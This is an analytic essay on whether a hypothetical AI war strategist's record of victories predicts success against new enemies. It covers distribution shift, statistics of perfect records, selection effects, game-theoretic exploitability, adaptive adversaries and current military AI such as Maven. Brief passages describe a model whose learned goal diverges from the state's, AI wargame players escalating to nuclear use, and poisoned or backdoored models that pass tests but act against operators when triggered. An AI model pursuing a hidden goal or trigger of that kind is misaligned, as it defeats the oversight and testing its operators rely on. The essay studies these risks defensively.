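# Why an AI strategist's past success may not carry over to new enemies and new conditions

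## An AI strategist and its record of success

An AI strategist is an AI system that recommends or decides how a state fights a war. Its work can range from choosing campaigns (where to attack, with what, and in which order) to choosing war aims (what the state should demand before it stops fighting). Armed forces already use AI for narrower jobs, chiefly sorting intelligence and proposing targets. An AI strategist's record consists of the results of its past advice or decisions in wars, exercises or games. A state with such a system would eventually have to decide how much to rely on that record in a new war.

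### Four short wars

A hypothetical middle-sized state with rivals on three of its borders gives its general staff an AI strategist. Over seven years the state fights four wars against its neighbours and wins them all, the longest in five weeks. Before each war the strategist proposes where to break through, which reserves to hold back, when to offer terms and what to ask for. The cabinet overrules it several times in the first war but never in the fourth.

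All four enemies fielded conventional armies that moved by road over flat, open country. None had studied the strategist, and each asked for peace as soon as it had lost a fair part of its land. In every war the government wanted a quiet border, few deaths and no wider conflict, and it achieved all three by taking land quickly.

A fifth war is now in prospect. This enemy lies across a strait and has a great many cheap drones, and its officers have studied the four earlier campaigns for years. Most of the ministers want to follow the strategist again because they believe that, having won before, it will win again and do so for their purposes.

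The ministers predict that the strategist will keep winning and that what it wins will be what the state wants. Both predictions assume, though the ministers have not said so, that the fifth war is the same sort of war as the first four. The four victories look like evidence for both predictions because skill and service to the state went together each time. It is reasonable to give weight to those results, since states have always picked generals partly by their records.

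### Policy, training and testing

An AI strategist chooses its actions by a policy, which in AI research means a rule that turns a situation into an action. Programmers can write such a rule by hand, for example to strike the enemy's fuel depots first if they lie within a day's drive of the front. Many modern systems learn their policy instead. In training, developers run the system through many situations drawn from old campaigns, exercises and simulated wars, score what it does, and use the scores to adjust the numbers inside it so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Nobody writes down the resulting rule or can simply read it off the numbers.

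Developers therefore learn how a policy behaves largely by testing it. They give the finished system situations that it did not train on and count how often it does well. The result is a fair guide to how it will do in other situations of the same kind, provided that they occur about as often as they did in the test. Statisticians call a range of situations, together with the frequency of each, a distribution. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which a system trained or passed its tests and those it now faces. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) notes that developers may train a model on material unlike what it later meets, and that it may then malfunction or produce false information outside its training environment. A policy can choose worse actions in new conditions even if the policy itself has not changed.

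The four wars were in effect four more tests of the strategist. They impress the cabinet because they were harsher and more realistic than anything the developers could have staged. But the state happened to fight all four on open ground, against road-bound armies whose governments gave in early, so they tested the strategist only under those conditions.

### Where the inference can break

The enemy may react to the strategist's habits. For example, officers who notice that it attacks fuel depots early may leave one lightly guarded, mine the roads that lead to it and wait.

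Conditions may differ from those in which the strategist succeeded, even if the enemy has never considered the strategist. For example, the kind of armoured attack that once crossed a plain in three days may stall on a defended beach under swarms of drones, and a strategist that has learned no better method will order another.

Or the strategist's goal may diverge from the state's. The strategist takes land as quickly and cleverly as before, but the new enemy does not ask for peace when it loses land, and the state ends up with an occupation and a widening war that its government never wanted.

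The system's learned goal can differ from the intended one in this way because taking land fast and securing a quiet border required the same orders in all four wars. A system that had learned to pursue land and one that had learned to pursue a quiet border would have the same record, so the cabinet could not have told from the victories which one it had. Researchers have produced the same pattern in experiments with much simpler systems.

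The strategist can fail in any of these three ways even if it reports its plans and reasons honestly throughout.

All three have counterparts in more modest systems. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military AI by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes an enemy who feeds a system false sensor data, a system that does badly against irregular tactics after its developers rewarded it for decisions that fit existing doctrine, and a system that learns to prefer low-value targets because they are easy to confirm. According to the memo, failures of these general types have turned up in experiments with the most advanced models. Its military examples are plausible illustrations, and it reports no operation in which they happened.

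### What armed forces use in late 2026

The AI systems now used in war are decision-support systems, software that processes data to help people decide. Militaries have had them since the 1970s, according to Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) in *Stop Saying "AI"*. The early ones followed decision trees that experts built by hand, and the newer ones learn from data. Wood and colleagues closely examine two uses, processing intelligence and nominating targets. They also argue that a criticism of one kind of military AI often does not transfer to another. The same caution applies to praise, since a system's success at finding radar stations doesn't show that it would be good at choosing wars.

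Rosen and Anderson-Samways give a worked example of how such a system operates. Analysts ask for targets in an area. The software combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it, and the system matches aircraft or other platforms to munitions. When the target seems about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only forces already in place, and the system offers a strike with a larger blast radius and a revised estimate of harm. Officers and a military lawyer then weigh the risk of letting the target escape against the added danger to civilians.

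The best-known real system is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military. Maven began in 2017 as software for finding objects in drone footage. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can now use it to list targets by type, rank them by strategic importance, find the unit best placed to strike, and generate a course of action, a military term for one worked-out option. After a strike, it can go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Defence officials claim they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that by September a Pentagon official put the number of users above 100,000.

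Maven is one of many military uses of AI. US defence officials counted 378 uses across the department in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. NATO acquired its own version of Maven in 2025, and both sides in Ukraine use AI to process data and select targets, according to Chatham House. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that Russia, China and Israel are also adopting such systems, for work that includes logistics and cyber operations. The article says the systems are spreading quickly because militaries believe they are working, which is the ministers' inference on a smaller scale.

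Official American documents now call all of this "super intelligence". An executive order of September 2026 requires every federal agency to use the term, and the Pentagon office that runs Maven is now called the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) points out in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new name does not mark a technical milestone.

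#### From targets to plans

The US Air Force has also tested AI for planning. In a 2025 experiment called DASH-2, algorithms produced attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but some of the plans would not have worked, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The results of the next experiment, DASH 3, look far better. The best system took less than a minute per plan, and evaluators rated 97 percent of its plans viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were rated viable, according to the Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

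War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* explains that "viable", in the 97 percent figure, meant roughly that a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the make-up of the force. The figure does not measure how often the plans would win or how they would fare against an enemy who changes his own plans. The essay also reports that the figure came from a single vendor, which had cleaned and standardised the data before its software was given the problem, and that the trial lasted two weeks. A headquarters under attack gets no such preparation, so even this small and recent record involves a distribution shift between the test and the job.

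Two American projects reach higher than single attack plans. Thunderforge, which the firm Scale AI is developing with the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, was to begin by supporting the US commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. DefenseScoop (2025) listed its expected tasks as campaign development, the allocation of resources across a theatre, and strategic assessment. Agent Network, launched in June 2026, scans intelligence continuously and turns it into options for commanders within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the system does not select or strike targets on its own and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. (Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.)

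#### Does any AI system set strategy?

Hochfellner (2026) explains in *Operational Art In The Digital Age* that most Western armed forces have an operational level of command between strategy and tactics, which translates strategic objectives into tactical actions. Thunderforge and Agent Network work at that level or below it, with some support for the strategic level. None of these public accounts describes an AI system that chooses a state's war aims or decides which wars the state fights. The strategist of the four short wars is hypothetical.

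Secrecy weakens that finding somewhat. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) write in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that security restrictions make it hard to judge how mature even the planning systems are. Two of the three researchers work for South Korea's defence ministry or its weapons research agency. A state would also have little reason to announce that it had let an AI system shape its war aims.

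Software could also come to influence strategy less directly. A list that ranks targets by strategic importance already contains a judgement about what matters in the war. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such systems structure a decision before any human is involved, even where a human formally authorises the strike. Adm. Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the war with Iran, said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. His statement is compatible with their argument, because an officer can choose freely from a list of twenty targets without having decided what goes on the list. This falls well short of a machine setting war aims, but the hypothetical strategist's role could grow out of the roles software already has without anyone deciding to create it.

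AI systems act as strategists in games. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes a planned contest in which US service members face an AI-controlled adversary, with simulated drone swarms and carrier groups. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, in War on the Rocks, describes a game in which a team of wargamers had AI players run two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. In two versions of the game, the players set their own agendas and found ways out of the crisis, even after the team gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. In the third version, the team told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. The team ran each version only a few times and warns that it cannot say what caused the change. Still, anyone who judged the players by the first two versions would have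 expected restraint in the third.

#### Trusting results as a matter of budget

The ministers' inference has a counterpart in American spending rules. In a memorandum of January 2026, the Department of War (2026) ordered AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", along with measures of how much people use each AI system and how much it affects missions. The department is to use those measures as its main basis for deciding which systems get more money and which to drop. So a system that did well in the last operation will tend to have a larger part in the next. To deal with enemies who adapt, the memorandum calls for constant field trials and for updates that come faster than the enemy can adjust. It is less cautious about alignment, the match between what a system pursues and what its users want, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks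 of imperfect alignment".

The same memorandum calls for the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Each replacement can bring a new policy, but the system keeps its name and reputation. If the hypothetical state replaced its models this way, the model advising it in the fifth war might not have advised it in any of the first four.

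## How much a run of victories can prove

Suppose the hypothetical state never replaced its model, so it used the same system in all four victories. The ministers still need four premises before they can expect a fifth: the strategist has fought enough wars, the results are independent, the fifth war resembles the earlier ones, and the strategist, rather than a stronger army, brought about the wins. Independence means that, once the general loss rate is known, the result of one war doesn't help predict the result of another.

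### The arithmetic of a perfect record

A strategist that has never lost may still have a loss rate well above zero. Let p be the chance that it loses any one war. If the wars are independent, the chance that it wins n in a row is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians call a result surprising if it had less than a 5 percent chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the largest loss rate at which an unbroken run would not be surprising. This 95 percent upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

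| Independent wins without a loss | 95% upper bound on the loss rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Twenty straight wins are compatible with a strategist that loses about one campaign in seven. The victories in the four wars are compatible with one that loses half its wars, since it would win four in a row one time in 16. If 16 states each fought four wars on the advice of a system no better than a coin toss, on average one would win all four, and that state would be the most eager to fight again.

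An upper bound is a worst case, and a cabinet may reasonably want a best guess instead. Laplace's rule of succession gives one. It treats every loss rate as equally likely at the outset, and after n straight wins it puts the chance of losing the next war at 1/(n + 2). That is one in six after four wins and one in 22 after 20. A government might accept a one-in-six risk of losing if it has to fight, but probably should not if it could stay at peace.

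### Campaigns that count as one

The general staff could make its evidence look stronger by counting campaigns instead of wars, for example by reporting five wars of four campaigns each as 20 campaigns without a loss. But campaigns in the same war are not independent tests, because they share an enemy with the same generals, codes and stocks of shells. If the strategist's side read the enemy's codes in the first week, that advantage helped it in all four campaigns. Each victory also makes the next one easier, because the enemy has fewer tanks and less fuel left.

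In the extreme case the first campaign of each war settles the other three. The 20 campaigns then amount to five independent cases, and the upper bound on the loss rate rises from 14 percent to 45 percent. For cases in between, statisticians divide the number of campaigns by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of campaigns per war and r is the correlation between results in the same war. With r at 0.5, the 20 campaigns are worth about eight independent ones and the bound is about 31 percent. (The formula comes from work on averages in surveys, so it is only a rough guide here.)

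The staff can't estimate r from a perfect record, because correlation would appear as losses bunched in the same wars, and there are no losses. They have to judge it from what they know of the campaigns. They might well decide that even the four wars count as fewer than four independent cases, since open country and road-bound enemies helped the strategist every time.

People under pressure are unlikely to make this correction. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) imagine a military AI that performs almost flawlessly for seven days of a crisis around North America, predicting cyberattacks and guiding destroyers to drone swarms. It then urges an officer in Europe to open fire over the Baltics, and a colleague reassures her that it was almost always right in training. Trusting the AI because of those seven days would be a natural mistake, since it made many interceptions, but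 they all came from one crisis on another continent.

### Enemies who choose to fight

Even a long series of independent wars is useful evidence for the cabinet only if the next war resembles them. There is little historical reason to expect that. According to Wilcox and Metcalf, Lawrence Freedman studied command decisions from the Korean War to the present and found no meaningful pattern in them. The next war may differ because it involves a new theatre or a new weapon. It may also differ because an enemy usually has some choice about whether to fight, and he bases that choice on his chances of winning.

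In *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002), the political scientist James Fearon worked out how such choices affect historical evidence. He was trying to explain a dispute about how often a threat stops an attack once a crisis has begun. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett had counted 34 successes in 58 crises. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed most of the same cases, accepted only ten as real tests of deterrence, and found at most two successes. They excluded many cases because they saw too little evidence that the attacker or the defender was serious.

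Fearon argued that if governments weigh their chances before acting, more believable threats will fail more often across many crises, even though in any single crisis a more believable threat would work better. A leader who makes a threat and then backs down usually loses support at home, so a government hoping for easy gains will challenge only a defender who seems unlikely to resist. If everyone expects the defender to fight, only the few governments that want something badly enough to risk a war will still challenge him. In 1914 Serbia's mobilisation was entirely believable, but it did not make Austria-Hungary back down, because Austria-Hungary had sent an ultimatum that it expected Serbia to reject. In 1903 Germany used gunboats to press Venezuela over debts and did not expect American resistance. It accepted arbitration after the United States gathered a fleet in the Caribbean, although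 historians dispute whether the American moves amounted to a credible threat.

A reputation for winning should deter the enemies who are easiest to beat, so those who still fight will be harder to beat on average. Suppose that 1,000 possible enemies face a state with an AI strategist. Of these, 800 have no effective way to counter it, and it would beat them 95 percent of the time. The other 200 do, and it would beat them only 40 percent of the time. If all of them fought, the strategist would win 840 wars, or 84 percent. But enemies who expect to lose mostly give way. Suppose 10 percent of the first group fight and 60 percent of the second. The strategist then wins 76 of 80 wars against the first group and 48 of 120 against the second, for a total of 124 out of 200, or 62 percent.

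The strategist's policy is the same in both calculations. Before it had a reputation, enemies would have fought it without regard to whether they had an answer, and at 84 percent it would have won its first four wars about half the time. So a system of this kind could easily have built the ministers' record and still be due for a much harder fifth war. That war's enemy has studied the strategist for years and is still willing to fight, which is some evidence that he thinks he has an answer. (A policy's exploitability, meaning how much it loses to an enemy with the best possible answer, is a separate quantity that a win rate does not measure.)

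The drop from 84 to 62 percent depends on how well enemies can judge their chances. If only 20 percent of the second group fought, the expected win rate would be 77 percent, and if both groups fought equally often, there would be no drop. Lebow and Stein would probably expect a weaker effect than Fearon does. They blame failures of deterrence on psychological biases that lead strongly motivated leaders to ignore warnings, and such leaders might go to war without any way to counter the strategist. Fearon's evidence is a model, the pattern in Lebow and Stein's recoded cases, and a few crises he chose as illustrations. This evidence makes the effect plausible but does not measure its size.

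Selection also has a benefit for the state. In the example, the strategist's reputation deters most enemies, so the state fights 200 wars instead of 1,000 and loses 76 instead of 160. But this doesn't help a cabinet that already expects a war.

The state also chooses which wars to fight. A confident cabinet is likely to begin with the neighbour it expects to beat most easily, and a record built that way will overstate the strategist's chances against the others.

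### Whose victories they were

The strategist might also deserve little credit for its wins. If the hypothetical state had so many more tanks and aircraft than its neighbours that any competent staff had a 90 percent chance of winning each war, an ordinary staff would have won all four about 66 percent of the time. A brilliant strategist with a 99 percent chance of winning each war would have won all four about 96 percent of the time. Four victories are therefore only about one and a half times as likely with the brilliant strategist, which is weak evidence of brilliance. To get stronger evidence, the state needs a comparison, such as a human staff planning the same campaigns with the same forces in simulation.

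If some of the proposals that the cabinet's ministers rejected in the first war would have ended in disaster, the ministers share credit with the strategist for the early success. By the fourth war, they had stopped contributing.

People can quickly stop correcting an AI system's mistakes. At a US Army War College game in July 2025, according to Wilcox and Metcalf, one team asked an AI system called Donovan early on for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. Half an hour into play the team saw the flaw, but one member still deferred to the system, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and one team is a small sample. But if a team can defer to a plan it knows is faulty, a cabinet may do so more readily after four victories.

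### Millennium Challenge 2002

Exercises supply cases more easily than wars do, and a state can run many of them. A win in an exercise is evidence only if the other side could have won. In the summer of 2002 the US military ran a very large exercise in which the other side won, and then ran the rest of it differently.

The military exercise Millennium Challenge 2002 lasted from 24 July to 15 August, cost about $250 million and involved about 13,500 people, some in computer simulations and others in live manoeuvres. It tested a concept called rapid decisive operations, not an AI strategist. Under this concept, American forces would use superior information to defeat a regional power quickly. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes the exercise as the most extensive and realistic assessment of the command's concepts up to that time.

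The war game was set in 2007, and the American side was called Blue. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played its opponent, Red, the rogue southern commander of an invented Gulf state. Jones reports in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, said publicly that Van Riper had a chance to win.

Van Riper's classified account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), is the main first-hand source for what followed. The Pentagon declassified part of it eleven years after Jones's request, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024).

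Van Riper knew that Blue could intercept electronic messages, so he sent the most sensitive ones by courier, and his control towers signalled to aircraft with lights. Although Blue's database described these methods, Blue expected him to switch to mobile and satellite phones, which it could listen to, once it had destroyed parts of his communications network. Blue then issued a list of demands with a deadline of 27 July. Van Riper tried twice to open talks, without success. On 26 July he rehearsed an air attack with about two-thirds of the aircraft he planned to use, and Blue did not react. Early the next morning a second group of Blue amphibious ships came through the strait, and he decided he had to strike first.

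Red overwhelmed the fleet's defences with missiles fired from commercial ships and from aircraft that kept radio silence. Jones puts the loss at 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, within ten minutes, while Just Security's *What A War Game Already Told Us About Iran* puts it at 16 warships. Blue had some warning from an intelligence summary of 15 July, which reported that Red seemed to be training to hit a major American ship with missiles from sea and air at almost the same moment.

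Joint Forces Command paused the game, refloated most of the fleet and restarted. The exercise's control group ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper calls this a "re-engineered" number, based on the fewest ships that Blue needed to carry on.

Some restrictions on Red predated the strike. Red could not begin a significant attack at night or interfere while Blue's forces moved into the region. From 29 July the exercise director also sent orders directly to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. The control group told Red's air defence units to switch on their radars and absorb Blue's strikes, and planned to turn the units off if the strikes did not work. It forbade Red to use chemical weapons. Later it had the defenders of two of the four islands surrender because Blue could not gather enough force to attack them all.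 Blue's sensors could not find Van Riper's character, so the organisers scripted his location every day from 5 August until his planned death on the 9th. Even then, Red controlled its southern mainland at the end.

Van Riper had an obvious interest in his own account, but Kernan conceded much of it in a Pentagon briefing that September, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He confirmed that Red had sunk the fleet, but blamed the simulation. The live ships had to keep to fixed training lanes near the coast, and the software put their simulated counterparts there too, although the Navy would normally have fought from beyond the horizon. The organisers had also switched off the ships' simulated self-defence systems because these kept firing at civilian traffic. Kernan attributed the restrictions to the timetable; the transport aircraft, for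 example, were available for only 36 hours. He emphatically denied that anyone had fixed the result in advance.

Kernan's explanation makes Red's victory weaker evidence of how a real battle would go. Van Riper's report addresses only part of that explanation. After the organisers found that some of Blue's defensive missiles could not hit air-launched missiles in the simulation, a retired naval officer reviewed the losses. He removed every hit by an air-launched missile and concluded that Blue would have lost just one ship fewer. His review does not account for the position of the ships, or for surface-launched missiles that working defences might have stopped.

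The explanation does not make Blue's later victory stronger evidence. Kernan said of one raid, which the organisers had forced on Blue's commander, that winning mattered less than whether the commander could gather intelligence, plan and pass on orders quickly. A scripted enemy may be good enough for that test, but beating one cannot show that the concept wins wars, and some participants came close to concluding that it did. *Expeditionary Test*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Lieutenant General William Hobbins, who led Blue's air and space forces, said stealth aircraft had been able to "kick down the door" of the enemy's air defences. Some of Red's batteries were already out of action by 29 July, so part of that success may have been genuine, but nobody can tell how much because of the orders given to the remaining batteries.

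The exercise also shows how a side can win because of the weapons it has. Blue fired 67 more ship-launched missiles at Red's ballistic missiles than the Navy would have owned, even if the first 50 of the new type had arrived a year early. Van Riper warned against drawing any conclusion from Blue's success in shooting down those ballistic missiles.

A win that the organisers have guaranteed does not add to n, because Blue would have won whether its concept was good or bad. Cancelling a loss distorts the record more. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002), Japanese officers rehearsed the Battle of Midway in a war game that sank several of their carriers, and the umpires cancelled the sinkings to spare their superiors' feelings. If a state has cancelled one such loss and reports 20 wins out of 20, its true record is 19 out of 20, and the upper bound on its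 loss rate is about 22 percent instead of 14.

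## How an enemy who studies a strategist can beat it

Suppose the hypothetical state's record is honest, nobody cancelled a loss, and the strategist deserves most of the credit for the wins. The record still shows only how the strategist did against the defences past enemies chose. An enemy who has studied the strategist will use what he learned to choose his defence. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, gives a way to work out how much difference that can make.

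### Two plans and two defences

In a simple war, the strategist picks one of two plans and the enemy picks one of two defences, and neither sees the other's choice in time to react. Plan A is the fast armoured thrust used in the four short wars, and plan B is a slow advance on a broad front. In defence X the enemy holds the border in strength, and in defence Y it gives up ground and then cuts the roads behind the attacker. The numbers are the strategist's chances of winning.

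| | Defence X | Defence Y |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 90% | 20% |
| Plan B | 40% | 70% |

Past enemies chose X nine times in ten, so a strategist that always picks A will have won 83 percent of its wars (0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 20), and one that always picks B will have won 43 percent.

A best response is the choice that does best against one known policy. The best response to "always A" is Y, and against Y the strategist wins only 20 percent of the time. The enemy can choose Y without a bigger army or a new weapon. Earlier enemies could have chosen Y too, and one in ten did.

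The strategist can protect itself by choosing at random. If it picks A with probability p and B otherwise, it wins 40 + 50p percent of the time against X and 70 − 50p percent against Y. These rates are equal when p is 0.3, so a strategist that picks A 30 percent of the time wins 55 percent of the time against either defence, and an enemy who knows these odds gains nothing from them. No policy can guarantee more, because an enemy who tosses a coin between X and Y holds both plans to 55 percent.

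This 55 percent is the game's minimax value, the most the strategist can guarantee itself whatever the enemy does. Every finite two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, has such a value. Karlin and Peres (2015) stress in *Game Theory, Alive* that the guarantee holds even if each player knows the other's strategy.

A policy's exploitability is the gap between the minimax value, here 55 percent, and what the policy achieves against the enemy's best response to it. "Always A" achieves 20 percent against its best response, so its exploitability is 35 points. "Always B" achieves 40 percent against X, its best response, so its exploitability is 15 points. The 30/70 mixture has an exploitability of zero.

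But the mixture would have won only 55 percent of the past wars, while "always A" won 83 percent, so the less exploitable strategist has the worse record. Raising the chance of picking A by ten percentage points adds four points to the win rate against the old enemies. Once that chance is above 30 percent, each such increase also lowers the worst-case win rate by five points.

A cabinet that chooses its strategist by its record will therefore tend to choose an exploitable one. Suppose that half of a large group of states use "always A", the other half use the mixture, and each state fights four wars against the old kind of enemy. About 47 percent of the states using "always A" win all four, compared with 9 percent of those using the mixture, so about five in six of the undefeated states use "always A". If all the undefeated states then met an enemy who had found the best response, they would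 win about 26 percent of those wars.

### Poker programs with good results and bad worst cases

The percentages in the table are invented, but researchers have measured the same gap in real competitions. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) calculated exactly how much several programs for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes would lose to their best responses. The game has about 9 × 10^17 states, so checking each one once would take ten years at three billion states a second. The researchers cut the time to just over a day on 72 processors, mainly by processing together all the states that look the same to an onlooker who can't see the private cards.

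Johanson and colleagues examined programs from a 2010 competition and measured losses in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets, per hand. By a professional's rule of thumb, a strong player should win at least 50 of these units per hand, and a player who folds every hand loses 750. The top-ranked program, Rockhopper, would have lost 300 to its best response. One version of Hyperborean would have lost only 135, although it had lost to Rockhopper in the competition by about 3 units a hand. PULPO, which won the event that rewarded taking the most from the whole field, would have lost 399. The researchers explain that PULPO accepts larger worst-case losses in return for better results against weak opponents, as "always A" does in the table.

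They also found a problem with training on a simplified game. The full game was too large to solve, so developers trained their programs on a smaller version that treated similar hands as the same. With more training, the programs became steadily less exploitable in the small game, but in the full game their exploitability fell quickly at first and then slowly rose. The same could happen to a strategist trained in simulated wars, and its developers would miss the rise if they tested it only in the simulation.

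The gap is larger when players may bet any amount. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested four leading programs, two of which had come second and third in that year's competition, where the top three finished within 24 units per hand of one another. Lisý and Bowling then built a crude opponent that looked only one move ahead but knew how likely a program was to make each move with each possible hand. It won thousands of units per hand. Every program tested would have been less exploitable if it had folded every time.

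An opponent at the table can't see those probabilities, so such losses are unlikely in an ordinary match. But the experiment shows that a program's success can depend heavily on its opponents not knowing its strategy.

### Learning against an enemy who reacts

A fixed enemy keeps the same habits whatever the strategist does, such as choosing X nine times in ten, so the strategist can learn them. Against an adaptive enemy, the strategist's choice today also changes what the enemy does tomorrow, which undermines the usual way of measuring whether a system has learned.

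The usual measure is regret, which compares what a player lost over many rounds with what it would have lost by always using the single best action, assuming the opponent's moves would have been the same. Suppose an enemy always prepares for the plan he saw in the last war, so he uses Y after A and X after B. A strategist that always picks A faces Y and wins 20 percent of the time. Its regret is 50 points a war, because B wins 70 percent of the time against Y. But a strategist that always picked B would face X and win only 40 percent of the time, so always picking A actually lowers the win rate by 20 points.

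Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a measure called policy regret that corrects this:

policy regret = E[Σ f_t(X_1, …, X_t)] − min over y of Σ f_t(y, …, y)

Here f_t is the loss in round t. It lies between 0 and 1 and can depend on all the player's actions so far. X_1 to X_t are those actions, E is the average over the player's random choices, and the sums run over all T rounds. The second term is the loss the player would have suffered by using one action y in every round, with the enemy reacting to that. A player has learned successfully if its policy regret grows more slowly than T, because the average regret per round then shrinks towards zero.

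Their first theorem is that for any way of playing, there is an adaptive enemy against whom policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Take an action y that the player has some chance p of using in the first round. The enemy does no harm in that round. If the player used y, the enemy inflicts the maximum loss in every later round, and otherwise he inflicts none. The player's expected loss is about pT, while repeating some other action from the start would have led to no loss. By the time the player has any information about the enemy, nothing it does can help. Its ordinary regret is still zero, because every action in a given round leads to the same loss.

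The theorem depends on the enemy being free to respond in any way, even a pointlessly vindictive one, and having unlimited memory. It shows that no learner is safe against all adaptive enemies, not that every adaptive enemy defeats every learner.

Their second theorem covers enemies who react only to the player's last m actions. A player can succeed against them by repeating each action for more than m rounds and judging it by its average result before choosing again. But this repetition slows learning. When the player chooses among a fixed set of actions, the bound on policy regret over T rounds grows as T^(2/3), so the bound on average regret per round shrinks as 1/T^(1/3). Cutting that average bound to a tenth takes a thousand times as many rounds.

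Neither theorem helps the hypothetical state much. If the enemy remembers the last three wars, the second method requires the strategist to fight at least four with the same plan before judging it, and four wars took the state seven years. Real enemies also keep archives, so they may remember more than three wars. And some first moves in war do have permanent effects. For example, after a massacre in the opening campaign, the other side may refuse every later offer of terms.

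### How an enemy learns the policy

The easiest way for an enemy to learn how the strategist chooses its plans is to study its past campaigns. In the table, Y becomes the better defence once the strategist picks A more than 30 percent of the time. A strategist that picked A exactly 30 percent of the time would have less than a 1 percent chance of using it in four wars out of four. So an enemy who has seen plan A four times can choose Y with some confidence, while the ministers, looking at the same four wars, cannot rule out a loss rate of 53 percent. The enemy needs less evidence because he only has to know whether the strategist picks A more than 30 percent of the time.

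An enemy learns less from a real campaign than in this two-plan case, because there are far more plans to choose from and the enemy sees what the strategist did but not why. The enemy can see that the strategist habitually attacks fuel depots, but if the strategist has never lost a port, the enemy can't see what it would do after losing one.

A copy of the system would fill that gap. According to the Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, an adversary can use espionage and hacking to try to steal a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The report is based on a study of possible futures that used interviews and a workshop, so it isn't evidence that such a theft has happened. With the weights, an enemy could run the strategist through thousands of simulated wars and keep the defences that beat it, much as Lisý and Bowling's opponent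 consulted the poker programs before each move. The enemy would also need to know roughly what information the strategist receives, because the same model gives different advice on different data.

An enemy may be able to buy part of the system. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that military decision-support systems rely partly on commercial models, and that Anthropic's Claude is reportedly part of Maven. Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases, according to Homeland Security News Wire. Neither source reports that anyone has used a commercial model to predict an opponent's military system. But if a state builds its strategist on a model that anyone can buy, an enemy can legally study that model, though it would lack the state's own data and any further training the state has done.

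An enemy without a copy of the strategist could train a similar model on public accounts of its campaigns and practise against that. However, a weakness he finds in the similar model may not exist in the strategist. He could check by trying to exploit it in a border skirmish, though this might warn the strategist's owners.

### How an enemy misleads the system

An enemy who knows what the strategist looks for can also deceive it with false sensor data. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe this and the poisoning of training data, which teaches a system subtly wrong behaviour that is hard to detect later. Someone with access to the model could also plant a hidden trigger, so that the system behaves normally in tests but acts against its operators when a certain condition appears. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research suggesting that such behaviour can survive standard safety measures, including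 tests by people who are trying to provoke it. A strategist with a hidden trigger could therefore win every war against other enemies and still lose to the one who planted it.

The more sources an AI system uses, the more places an enemy has to plant false information. Homeland Security News Wire describes how militaries combine their own intelligence with commercial and public data, and how AI makes forged documents and synthetic images cheap to produce in bulk. The article reports that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial vessel after an AI system led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. It presents this as a risk of combining data and doesn't attribute the error to enemy deception, but an enemy who could cause such an error on purpose might start a crisis between two of its rivals.

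The enemy can mislead a learning system even if every report it receives is true. He could use X in a series of minor clashes and lose most of them, so that the strategist learns that A works, and then use Y in the war that matters.

The enemy can also deceive the AI indirectly, through the people who use it. The Atlantic Council's study concluded that people are the most vulnerable element of military AI because they fall for phishing and have biases. An officer who types a false assessment into the system may do as much damage as a hacker.

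### A simulated enemy who watches the bases

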